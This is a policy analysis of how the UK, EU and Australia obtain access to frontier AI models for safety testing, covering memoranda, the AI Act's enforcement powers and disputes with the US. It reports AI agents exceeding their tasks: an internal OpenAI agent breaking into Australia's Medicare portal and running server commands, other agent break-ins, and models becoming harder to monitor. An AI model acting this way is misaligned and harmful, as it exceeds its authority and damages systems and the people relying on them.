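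The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) summarises the result as an agreement to collaborate on testing the next generation of models for risks to national security, safety and society. A UK government press release states more precisely that governments "have a role in seeing that external safety testing of frontier AI models occurs".

That was a real change, because until then companies alone had been responsible for judging whether their models were safe. But the wording does not oblige any company to hand over a model, and it leaves open whether a government or a private firm does the testing. The governments' own commitments were just as loose. They stated a shared "ambition" to invest in public testing and said they would give other countries the results "where relevant".

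Britain acted on its part the same month by founding the AI Safety Institute. In its later response to the white paper consultation, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, the UK government described the institute as the first government-backed organisation of its kind in the world. The government kept the white paper's approach to legislation, but it now had its own staff to examine the models.

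The institute soon signed an agreement with its American counterpart to test models jointly and to share research, staff and access to models, according to AISI. The two institutes then jointly tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in late 2024.

The institute is large for a body of this kind. Its budget appears to be roughly $80 million a year, based on a comparison with the American centre in the Associated Press article *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). It employs more than a hundred technical experts, although it pays less than the private sector.

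The previous spending review had set aside £200 million, and the government's latest Budget added £500 million. The new money is to pay for tests of frontier models, for cyber defences that use AI, and for the protection of local councils, hospitals and schools. 10 Downing Street's announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, gives no separate figure for the institute.

### From safety to security

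The Labour government that took office in July 2024 returned to the theme of growth and launched the AI Opportunities Action Plan in January 2025. In a written parliamentary statement, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said the aim was to create "one of the biggest clusters of AI innovation in the world". He added that none of this would be possible without reducing the risks of AI, which he gave as his reason for renaming the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

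Kyle announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he said the institute's staff "are not looking into freedom of speech". The written statement added that their work did not focus on deciding what counts as bias or discrimination. GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* reported that the institute also set up a team to study the criminal misuse of AI.

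Kyle said the new name better described what the institute had always done. That largely fits its earlier work, since its published tests from 2024 concentrated on hacking, biology, autonomous work and safeguards. The American centre, by contrast, received several new tasks along with its new name in June 2025.

The institute still works on some social questions alongside security. Its later partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft both include research on how AI systems affect the people who talk to them.

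### What the memoranda promise

DSIT, the department that houses the institute, signed memoranda of understanding with three developers in 2025. The first, DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), is dated 13 February, the day before Kyle's speech, but already uses the institute's new name. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) followed in July, and the memorandum with Google DeepMind followed in December.

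On 5 May 2026, Britain's AISI announced a research partnership with Microsoft in *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety*. NIST announced CAISI's agreement with the company on the same day.

| Developer and date | Testing and research on risks | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2025 | The parties "will continue their research collaboration" on capabilities and security risks | AI tools for public services, scientific research, supply chains and infrastructure, start-ups, data on how people use AI |
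| OpenAI, July 2025 | Cooperation "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information with UK AISI | AI in justice, defence and education, help for small businesses, data centres |
| Google DeepMind, December 2025 | UK AISI gets "priority technical access" to frontier models, information on AI progress and risks, and joint research | Public services, a Gemini model for English schools, automated laboratories, tools for scientists, national cyber defence |
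| Microsoft, May 2026 | Research on how to evaluate high-risk abilities and safeguards | Research on conversational AI in sensitive situations |

The Anthropic memorandum has one sentence on the institute, which provides only for existing work to continue. Most of the text is about improving how citizens find government information and services online. That part led to DSIT choosing Anthropic to help build an assistant for GOV.UK, the government's main website. The assistant will first help people find work and training.

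OpenAI's commitments are weaker still. Cooperation only "may include" the information programme, so the company could comply with the memorandum without starting one. The infrastructure section is similarly tentative and mentions exploring OpenAI's participation in AI Growth Zones, areas the government has chosen for data centres. OpenAI (2025) announced the memorandum as a partnership "to deliver AI-driven growth", which accurately describes most of it.

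Google DeepMind made the only explicit commitment to provide models. It also agreed to share signs of accelerating AI progress and evidence of economic effects, which would help officials prepare for future models. The company is based in London, but the legal party to DSIT's memorandum is its parent, Google LLC of Mountain View, California.

Google DeepMind and the institute describe their new work together mainly as research. In *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, Isaac and Larter (2025) write that the company had worked with the institute on testing its most capable models since November 2023 and was now adding broader studies. One is on chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a person or another program reads a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Another examines models that follow instructions correctly but still harm a user's wellbeing. A third simulates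 real jobs to help predict how AI might affect employment.

The institute also works with companies that don't build frontier models. In February 2026, AISI announced a partnership on the security of voice AI with ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices.

### What they leave out

None of the three DSIT memoranda mentions testing a model before its release. The institute receives unreleased models, so this access must come through other arrangements with the developers. The memoranda allow for such arrangements, because each is "without prejudice" to binding agreements. But The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* describes the agreements that provide early access as voluntary too.

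The memorandum does not define "priority" or set a deadline, so Google could give the institute a new Gemini model on the morning it went on sale and argue that this was still priority access. If the testers then found that the model gave useful help with a biological weapon, they could warn Google and other parts of government, but they could not use the memorandum to stop or reverse the release.

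The memoranda also cover much else that the government wants from these companies besides testing. DSIT was responsible for an independent-minded tester while also seeking investment in data centres and buying software for public services. The DSIT (2025) press release on the Google DeepMind memorandum advertised more than £24 billion of private investment in British technology, secured in one month with the help of a wider deal with the United States.

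The Google DeepMind text addresses part of this problem, since participation is not to help or harm the company when it competes for government contracts. This protects its rivals, but it would not protect an evaluator whose harsh findings embarrassed a minister during an investment negotiation. No public evidence shows that ministers have softened a result for this reason, but the arrangement makes it more important that the institute can publish its findings.

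### What the institute published in 2026

On 13 April 2026, the institute published its evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview. In its summary, AISI reported further progress on capture-the-flag challenges and "significant improvement" on multi-step simulated attacks. The difference matters because a capture-the-flag challenge usually isolates one skill, while a long attack requires a model to find its way through a network, remember what it has learned and recover from its own mistakes.

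The institute's test of this kind is "The Last Ones", the 32-step simulated attack that it and CAISI later ran on Kimi K3. By July, the leading American models were completing nearly all of the steps on average, so the test could measure little further improvement. Evaluating stronger models requires harder networks, preferably with defenders who respond to the attack.

AISI reported in May that the length of the cyber tasks models can complete on their own had been doubling every few months, and that recent models had improved faster than earlier trends predicted. The institute called its set of tasks narrow, so the result does not show that every hacking skill is improving at that rate. Another report that month examined whether AI systems would become harder to oversee.

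These publications followed the institute's first Frontier AI Trends Report, which came out in December 2025 and drew on two years of evaluations. Together, they give the public more current information than the American centre does, because it has stopped publishing its safety evaluations.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, cite DSIT's annual report for the claim that the institute found dozens of vulnerabilities while evaluating models before release. This is better evidence of usefulness than a count of tests, because developers can fix a vulnerability. The evidence would be stronger if the department published how serious the flaws were and how many the companies fixed. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also mention that AI safety non-profits around the world have adopted the institute's testing software and that ten other countries have set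 up similar bodies.

The institute depends on developers to supply the models it reports on. A company that disliked a report could be slower to supply its next model, and the memoranda would give the institute no remedy. So far, the institute has still published unwelcome results, such as its success in breaking the safeguards of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024. But outsiders see only the published findings, so they cannot tell whether the institute left anything out to preserve its relationship with a developer.

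### The White House steps in

The institute had obtained Mythos Preview, but it did not get the later Mythos 5.1. In a September 2026 letter, quoted in the Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, the institute explained that Anthropic had made clear when it released Mythos 5.1 that no organisation outside the United States had access. The letter also mentions "long-standing arrangements to test models from major AI developers", which had not secured access to Mythos 5.1.

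Anthropic gave the institute no explanation, according to Bloomberg's reporting in NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. After its June dispute with the Commerce Department over Fable 5, the company had good reason to be careful about foreign access.

Later that month, Bloomberg and Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI as well as Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. On 25 September, Kelly (2026) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI* that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. British ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely.

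An American official could defend the request by arguing that if a model can attack computer networks, the developer's home government may want to understand it before another government receives it. But Britain is a close ally, and a second team of testers might find dangers that the first missed. The delay could also push the British test past the model's release.

Existing agreements between the two governments gave Britain little protection. The institutes' first agreement included sharing access to models. The White House's later *Memorandum of Understanding between the Government of the United States of America* and the British government has a clause on cooperation between CAISI and UK AISI, which covers measurement, standards, a better understanding of advanced models and staff exchanges. The clause does not guarantee that American companies may show their models to British officials.

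Narayan lobbied for a change, and the government raised the matter with American officials and the companies at the United Nations General Assembly and at a meeting of AI developers that King Charles hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that Washington had reversed its position. American developers could again give the institute early access without angering the administration, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

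Narayan confirmed the next day that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Google had the strongest British memorandum, but that may not explain why its model was available, since the reports of the White House's request named only OpenAI and Anthropic. Narayan's announcement did not list every model being tested, so it is unclear whether the institute had obtained Mythos 5.1.

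The reversal allows developers to share their models with Britain, but it does not give Britain a right to access them, and the White House may object again. When reporters asked how long the access would last, Narayan acknowledged that a country that depends on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

Cavanaugh and Camilleri think the institute should prove its value beyond its relationships with frontier developers, which would make it less vulnerable to decisions in Washington. For example, it could do more testing of open-weight models. It would still need early access to the leading closed models, because the most dangerous abilities have tended to appear in them first.

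### The missing bill

Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. By early December 2026, the government had not introduced a bill to do this, although Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights had called for AI legislation in September.

Ministers now want international agreement on common standards for advanced AI before they legislate at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). They hope to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, to establish those standards. Narayan argues that AI risks cross borders, and that a strict British law would not keep a dangerous foreign model out of the country because developers distribute increasingly capable models openly.

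In a speech on 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) argued that laws are not enough without people who can apply them. He recalled that early laws to protect children in factories achieved little until 1833, when the government created an inspectorate of four people for thousands of mills. He compared this with building up expertise in the AI Security Institute, and promised to "legislate wherever necessary".

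The comparison also supports the case for a bill. The factory inspectors of 1833 had a legal right to enter mills and question the workers. The institute has the expertise that Narayan values but no equivalent right to examine models.

The prime minister, Andy Burnham, took up the subject in late November after the institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to him about the risks. According to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*, they described the pace of progress as "highly uncertain" and warned that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them.

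On 30 November, Burnham told a committee of MPs that he wanted G20 members to sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI. It would have four parts:

- People should remain in control of AI systems and be able to step in when something goes wrong.
- Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks.
- AI should benefit the public, and developers should keep it out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

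The third part comes closest to the institute's work. It does not specify whether the experts would work for a government, see a model before its release or have any power over a developer that refused. The institute is to propose technical standards that could fill in some of these details.

The G20 leaders will not meet in Manchester until 27 and 28 November 2027. If the government waits for them, a British bill is at least a year away. Even then, the United States may not join an agreement, because Donald Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails. A weaker agreement without the United States could still help countries share standards, but the companies that matter most are American, so it would not give the institute access to models such as Mythos 5.1.

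When Burnham took office in July, he treated AI as a "largely peripheral" issue, according to a Financial Times piece quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*. A cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, in which he believes the attackers used AI tools, also changed his priorities. The Week also quotes the journalist Tom Ough, who thinks Britain could gain influence by developing open-weight models and building far more data centres. This would take years, but it would address Britain's dependence on technology that other countries control, a weakness Narayan admitted.

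The government may already be seeking some compulsory powers through a different law. According to Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, it added a clause to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in October that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns* reported that Narayan mentioned plans to strengthen the bill that month, but he spoke of protecting services such as hospitals and utilities. Downing Street's later summary covers essential services, data centres, IT providers and the reporting of serious attacks within 24 hours, but does not mention testing AI models.

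If Parliament passes the clause as Smith describes it, the institute or another British body could for the first time have a legal basis to demand a test. The power would work best against a company with staff, customers or computers in Britain. It would be much weaker in a dispute like the one in September. If Britain demanded a test of a model that the United States had banned from export, the American developer would have to break one country's law, and it would probably obey its own government.

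## The European Union: legal duties in place of agreements

The European Union already has the kind of power over foreign AI companies that Britain may be seeking. Its AI Act, adopted in June 2024, applies directly in every member state and covers any developer that puts a model on the European market, wherever the developer is based. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office. The Commission can demand access to these models and fine a developer that refuses, so the Office doesn't need a memorandum to get access.

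### Which models the Act covers

The Commission's guidelines count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. Developers of these models must keep technical documentation, explain each model's abilities and limits to the companies that build products on it, respect copyright, and publish a summary of the training data.

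The duty to test applies only to models with "systemic risk", the most advanced ones, whose failures could do harm across the Union. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to belong to this group once its training has used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's 2023 order. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure, or of learning that it will, so the AI Office may hear about a model well before its release. The developer can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also add models below the threshold, some of which are now very capable.

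Article 55 gives the developer four duties, which Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) summarises. The developer must evaluate the model, including through organised attempts to find weaknesses and ways to misuse it; assess and reduce the systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the model and the computers it runs on from attack. Publishing the weights does not exempt a developer from these duties. The American framework of June 2026, by contrast, reportedly excludes open-weight models.

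### What the Commission can demand

Unlike Biden's order, the AI Act lets officials check what developers report, in stages. Article 91 lets the Commission request documents and information. Article 92 lets the AI Office run its own evaluation of a model after consulting a board of member state representatives. It can do this if the company's information is not enough to judge whether it is complying with the Act, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a formal alert from the Commission's panel of independent scientists. When investigating systemic risks, the Office can test a model without first exhausting its requests for information.

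The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, specifies that the Commission may ask for a model's source code, its weights and the computers that host it. The Commission may also ask to inspect and change the model's internal state while it runs, and to have every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The developer must meet the deadline in the Commission's decision and may not impose technical limits that seriously hamper the evaluation. The Commission can also order companies to switch off their logs, whereas UK AISI had to ask them not to record its queries.

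The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the testing, and must first consider any contracts they have had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. The precaution is sensible, but many private evaluators earn their living from such contracts, so a strict reading would leave few experienced candidates.

If an evaluation raises serious concerns, Article 93 allows the Commission to require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can act sooner, including by temporarily keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the developer appears to have broken the Act. The US government had no comparable power when it wanted Claude Fable 5 offline, and used export controls. A European developer facing a fine would also get procedural rights that Anthropic lacked in June, including access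 to the evidence and at least 21 days to respond to the preliminary findings. The Commission can impose emergency measures before that procedure starts.

Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fixed sum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion. Refusing access to a model is one of the grounds for a fine, and Article 92, excerpted in Blue Note Logic's *Power to conduct evaluations*, requires each request for access to mention the penalty.

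### How a broad duty became a code

Article 55 does not specify how long an evaluation should take or who should run it. Article 56 leaves such details to codes of practice. Work on the code for general-purpose models began on 30 September 2024 with nearly 1,000 participants, including developers, academics and civil society groups, according to Agence Europe's *EU AI Office launches work on its code of practice*. Independent experts wrote the text, and the Commission received the final version on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the Act's deadline. *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, explains that the Commission and the member states' board then confirmed that following the code is an adequate way to show compliance.

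The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to developers of models with systemic risk. It requires them to examine every such model for four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

A developer that follows the safety chapter has to do the following:

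- **Test the model thoroughly.** The evaluators need enough time, usually at least 20 business days, as well as suitable staff, computing power and access, including to versions with few safeguards.
- **Bring in outsiders.** Qualified independent evaluators must test the model in addition to the company's own staff. The company can skip this step if the model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or if it looked early for qualified evaluators and found none.
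- **Report to the AI Office.** By the time the model goes on the market, the Office should have a "Model Report" with the test results, the outside evaluators' reports and the reasons for considering the risks acceptable. In some cases the full report can follow up to 15 business days later.
- **Report serious incidents.** The deadlines range from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms.

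The exception for companies that cannot find qualified evaluators could apply widely, depending on who counts as qualified. The AI Office has been consulting experts on this question, according to the European Commission's call for participants in a workshop on the subject.

The timing of the Model Report is a bigger weakness, because an official may first read it on the day the public gets the model. The report is also the developer's account of the tests, and the code does not give the AI Office the model itself.

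### Who signed, and what they gain

The European Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon and the French developer Mistral AI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show in another way that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and Alibaba are not on the list either.

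Signing the code is voluntary, but the duties behind it are mandatory. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that doesn't sign has to "demonstrate compliance through other means", while signatories can expect more trust. In *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, Bertuzzi (2025) expects signatories to face less scrutiny and smaller fines. The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. This exaggerates the pressure, since Meta didn't sign and still had a year before enforcement began. But a company that prefers its own method has to persuade the same officials who approved the code, and most would probably find it easier to sign.

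All five developers that had testing agreements with CAISI in May 2026 have signed at least the safety chapter. The voluntary instruments in the United States and Europe have therefore attracted much the same companies, but Europe has a law that also covers the rest.

Signing the code does not guarantee that a company follows it closely. The external evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, although Anthropic had already signed and the legal duties had begun in August 2025. Anthropic may have been entitled to one of the code's exceptions. Either way, the Commission could not have acted then, because its enforcement powers only began a year after the duties did.

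### The first four months of enforcement

Those powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply (Hill, 2025, *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). This delay matters little for closed frontier models, which developers soon replace, but people may keep using older open-weight models for years.

The AI Office sent its first requests for information later that month, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, which must be wrong, since Borak (2026) had reported on the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received a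 request. According to Mondaq, one set of questions covered training data and copyright, and another covered security, independent external evaluations and how companies monitor their models after release. Mätzler reports that developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions on their duties under Article 55.

Lawyers at Mondaq describe such requests as legally binding. But the letters were titled "Simple request for information", and under the Act's separate rules for AI systems a company is free to ignore a simple request. The title may have mattered little to model developers, because Article 101 allows fines for failing to answer a request under Article 91. The Commission has not had to test this. Henna Virkkunen, its vice-president for technology, said on 9 November that all the companies had replied and that her staff were analysing the answers, according to Diário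 de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*.

On 6 November the Office sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' break-ins during the summer. It asked how many incidents there had been, which had affected Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). Virkkunen acknowledged that the companies had filed incident reports, but told journalists that the Commission still lacked a full picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). She thought the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. If so, a duty to report incidents is of limited help, because developers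 cannot report those they have not noticed.

Some newspapers called the matter an investigation in October, but the questions they described match the general ones from August. In November, Virkkunen spoke of investigations as a possible later step. By early December, the Commission did not appear to have announced an evaluation under Article 92, a fine, or a finding that any developer had broken the rules on general-purpose models.

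### Whether the Act reaches an unreleased model

The incidents exposed a gap in the Act, which generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, though not tests in real-world conditions. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that some lawyers therefore think the Act did not apply to the Hugging Face attack. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* read the Act differently. The official said that the Commission will not apply the rules while a company is testing a model, but that they do apply once the model escapes and affects the EU market.

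Even under this broad reading, if the rules do not apply during testing, the AI Office probably cannot use Article 92 to demand access for evaluation to an unreleased model that has caused no problems. Virkkunen, however, says the Act covers a model's whole life cycle, and developers must evaluate a model before releasing it. The emergency power to prevent a model from "being made available on the market" also suggests that officials could intervene before release, though in EU product law that phrase can refer to further supply of a product already on sale. Only a court can settle the question, and a developer that wanted to withhold an unreleased model from the AI Office would have a credible argument.

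The EU's experience with Mythos shows that access can take months when officials have to ask for it. Anthropic offered access to the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, in late May 2026. Months of argument followed over the type and scope of access, and the American export controls of June complicated the talks further. ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by 10 September, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). The agency did not get the newer Mythos 5.1.

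The Commission had held its enforcement powers for over five weeks by then, yet its spokesman credited the access to "constructive engagement" with Anthropic and mentioned no legal demand. Anthropic had offered Mythos only to selected organisations, so it may have been unclear whether the model was on the European market. *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that OpenAI had already supplied ENISA with its latest models, including GPT-6 Astra.

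### The people who would do the testing

The AI Office had about 85 staff in early 2025. By June 2026 it had more than 140, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The rest of the Office does other work, such as promoting European AI and writing guidance on the Act.

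Pay is one obstacle to hiring. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* found posts advertised at $55,000 to $120,000 a year, taxed at low rates, while technical staff at leading AI companies can earn millions. Applications for the post of lead scientific adviser, who helps with model evaluations, closed in December 2024. The Commission had filled the post by August 2026 with Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*.

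The Office also has a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, who can raise the alert that leads to an evaluation, and ENISA helps it with cybersecurity. The European Commission explains in its answers to common questions that it has put technical assistance on AI safety out to tender, with one contract set aside for evaluating AI agents. Contractors could give the Office skills it cannot hire at its own salaries. The Office does not appear to have published any results from such work.

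| | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Right to demand a model | Yes, since August 2026, but doubtful before release | None |
| Specialist staff | Over 40 in the AI Office's safety unit | Over 100 technical staff at UK AISI |
| Mythos Preview | No early access reported | UK AISI published an evaluation in April 2026 |
| Mythos 5 | ENISA began testing by September 2026 | UK AISI helped test the safeguards on the same underlying model before its June release |
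| Mythos 5.1 | No access in September 2026 | No access in September 2026 |

### Legal power against technical capacity

Voluntary agreements have so far led to more government tests than legal duties have. The American institute published its first evaluation of a model less than three months after signing its memoranda in 2024. Four months into enforcement, the AI Office has collected answers to questionnaires. A legal right to inspect weights is of little use without people who know what to look for, and their inspections may come too late if they can only start once the model is on sale.

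Part of this gap is due to timing. Officials who can impose large fines have to follow procedures that an invited tester can skip, and it makes sense to read the companies' answers before deciding which model to test. The Act also makes developers evaluate their own models, and the code has them hire outsiders, so the AI Office does not have to run these tests itself. If every signatory does this properly for each new frontier model, the total number of tests will far exceed what 40 officials could manage.

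The Office would still rely on the companies' word for much of it. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, points out that developers decide for themselves what "safe" means, which results count as conclusive and when to stop testing. She proposes a public classification of such decisions, so that companies would have to disclose them but not decide in a particular way. This would make their reports easier to compare but would not show whether the reported results are correct. Uuk reports that in November a group of non-profits, members of the European Parliament and researchers asked EU leaders for the capacity to check developers' claims about computing power and test results. The group also wanted the Commission to move from questions to evaluations and, where necessary, fines and removal from the market.

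The best argument for legal duties is that they also bind companies that refuse voluntary agreements. A company such as Meta can decline both the code and an American testing agreement, but it must comply with the AI Act to keep selling its models in Europe. The August requests went to Chinese companies too, according to Arab 48. The Act adds less for open-weight Chinese models, since CAISI already tests those without permission. But it entitles the Commission to ask how a developer tested its model before release and what went wrong during training, which testers can't learn by downloading the model. Collecting a fine from a Chinese company that has no European office and only posts its weights online would be much harder.

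A statute should also be harder than an agreement for a foreign government to undermine. If the White House asked a developer to withhold new models from Europe, as it reportedly did with Britain, the developer would have to weigh the request against a fine of up to 3% of its turnover. The easiest way to avoid this conflict would be to keep the model off the European market, as long as the lost sales hurt the developer less than a dispute with Washington would.

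Several governments want to add the missing capacity. Finland and Estonia called for an independent European capacity to evaluate the most advanced models, according to Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave*. Hungary has proposed a Frontier AI Safety Team of EU experts who would join companies during development and testing, assess the risks, and slow or stop work on a dangerous model if necessary. Its technology minister, Zoltán Tanács, argued on 1 December that companies' voluntary commitments were not enough (444, *Tanács Zoltán*, 2026). The plan would address the problem of late access, but if the Act does not cover a model in the laboratory, the team would need a new law or the companies' permission to enter.

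Commission President Ursula von der Leyen took a less ambitious course in September, promising joint work with Britain, Canada and others on evaluating and verifying advanced models, according to Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* (2026). British specialists could in principle serve as the Commission's independent experts, which would combine Britain's testing experience with the Commission's right of access. They would then have to keep the developer's secrets, which would probably limit what they could share with their own institute.

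## Australia and Japan: agreements by countries without their own frontier developers

The European Union can threaten developers with fines because most would be reluctant to leave its market. Australia and Japan are smaller markets with no frontier developers, and both began without a legal right to examine a foreign company's model. They can offer customers, research partners and sites for data centres, and they have sought cooperation on AI safety in return.

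### Australia's plan and its new institute

In 2024 the Australian government was considering mandatory guardrails for high-risk uses of AI. The National AI Plan of 2 December 2025 relied on existing laws instead, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. *Keep Australians safe*, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' section of the plan on risk, leaves existing regulators in charge of harms in their own fields. It also announces an AI Safety Institute to advise them.

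Under the plan, the institute is to study both "upstream" risks, which come from what models can do and how companies build and train them, and "downstream" harms, which are the effects on people when someone uses a system. It is to monitor and test AI capabilities, publish research and share what it learns across government. But the plan does not explain how the institute would obtain a frontier model, and gives it no power over a developer that refused to supply one.

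The institute had A$29.9 million (about US$20 million) and was due to start work in early 2026, according to Global Government Forum's *Australian government releases national AI plan* (2025). On 25 May, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) still described the institute as "currently being established". Two months later, Fraser (2026) referred to its general manager's recent appointment.

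### What Anthropic promised, and what else was in the deal

The plan also committed the government to seek "collaborative arrangements" with leading AI companies. Anthropic signed the first on 1 April 2026. GovTech Review's *Federal government signs AI MOU with Microsoft* (2026) reports that Microsoft's, dated 23 April, was the second. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *About the arrangements* explains that none of the arrangements is legally binding or contains financial commitments or procurement preferences.

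The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding between the Australian Government and Anthropic* (2026) has one clause on the institute. It lists "technical exchanges and collaborations" meant to promote a shared understanding of AI capabilities and risks. The clause has no main verb, so it does not state that Anthropic "will" hold them. The memorandum does not mention access to models, before or after release, or the reporting of incidents. Google DeepMind's memorandum with Britain, which is also unenforceable, does include a promise of "priority technical access".

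Anthropic described the agreement more favourably, saying it would share its findings on new capabilities and risks with the institute and take part in "joint safety and security evaluations", a phrase that does not appear in the published text. The memorandum allows for separate arrangements, so an unpublished one may cover evaluations. If not, the promise exists only in a company announcement. GovTech Review's *Federal government and Anthropic sign MOU for AI safety research* (2026) compares the deal with Anthropic's arrangements with the American, British and Japanese institutes. The comparison makes the Australian text look stronger than it is, because the American and British institutes have tested Anthropic's models before release.

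Most of the memorandum is about the economy. The government is to use Anthropic's data on how people use AI to study AI's effects on mining, farming, health care and finance. The company also agreed to follow the government's expectations for data centres and to support start-ups and training. Separately, it gave four universities and medical research institutes A$3 million in Claude credits, according to Capital Brief's *Anthropic signs MoU with federal government to collaborate on AI*. Credits probably cost Anthropic less than the same sum in cash, and they encourage researchers to build their work around its product.

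Anthropic was planning a Sydney office and talking to Australian data-centre operators. w.media's *Australia signs AI MoU with Anthropic, flags data centre investment* reports that Robin Khuda, the founder of one of those operators, AirTrunk, called copyright "the elephant in the room". AI companies want to train on Australian books and music more freely, but the National AI Plan had ruled out a copyright exception for this, so the government withheld one of the few things it could have traded for real access to models.

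In December 2025, OpenAI signed a memorandum with NextDC, a data-centre operator, for a A$7 billion computing campus in Sydney (Dawn's *ChatGPT maker strikes deal on $4.6bn AI centre in Australia* (2025)). It does not appear to have a memorandum with the Australian government.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of a public model, was researching public spending on medicine. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. The agent found a way to run commands on the server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

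Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. The dates are in Australian time, which is why some other accounts put the breach on 18 June.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach during a review of past agent runs |
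| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address where the public can report security flaws to Services Australia, which runs Medicare |
| 11 September | Staff notice the email in a daily check, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the flaw, tells the signals intelligence agency and takes the portal offline |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of the breach |

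OpenAI therefore waited at least 29 days after finding the breach. It knew how to reach officials directly. Emails released by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) show that in August 2025 an OpenAI employee gave the department four days' confidential notice that the company was opening an Australian office.

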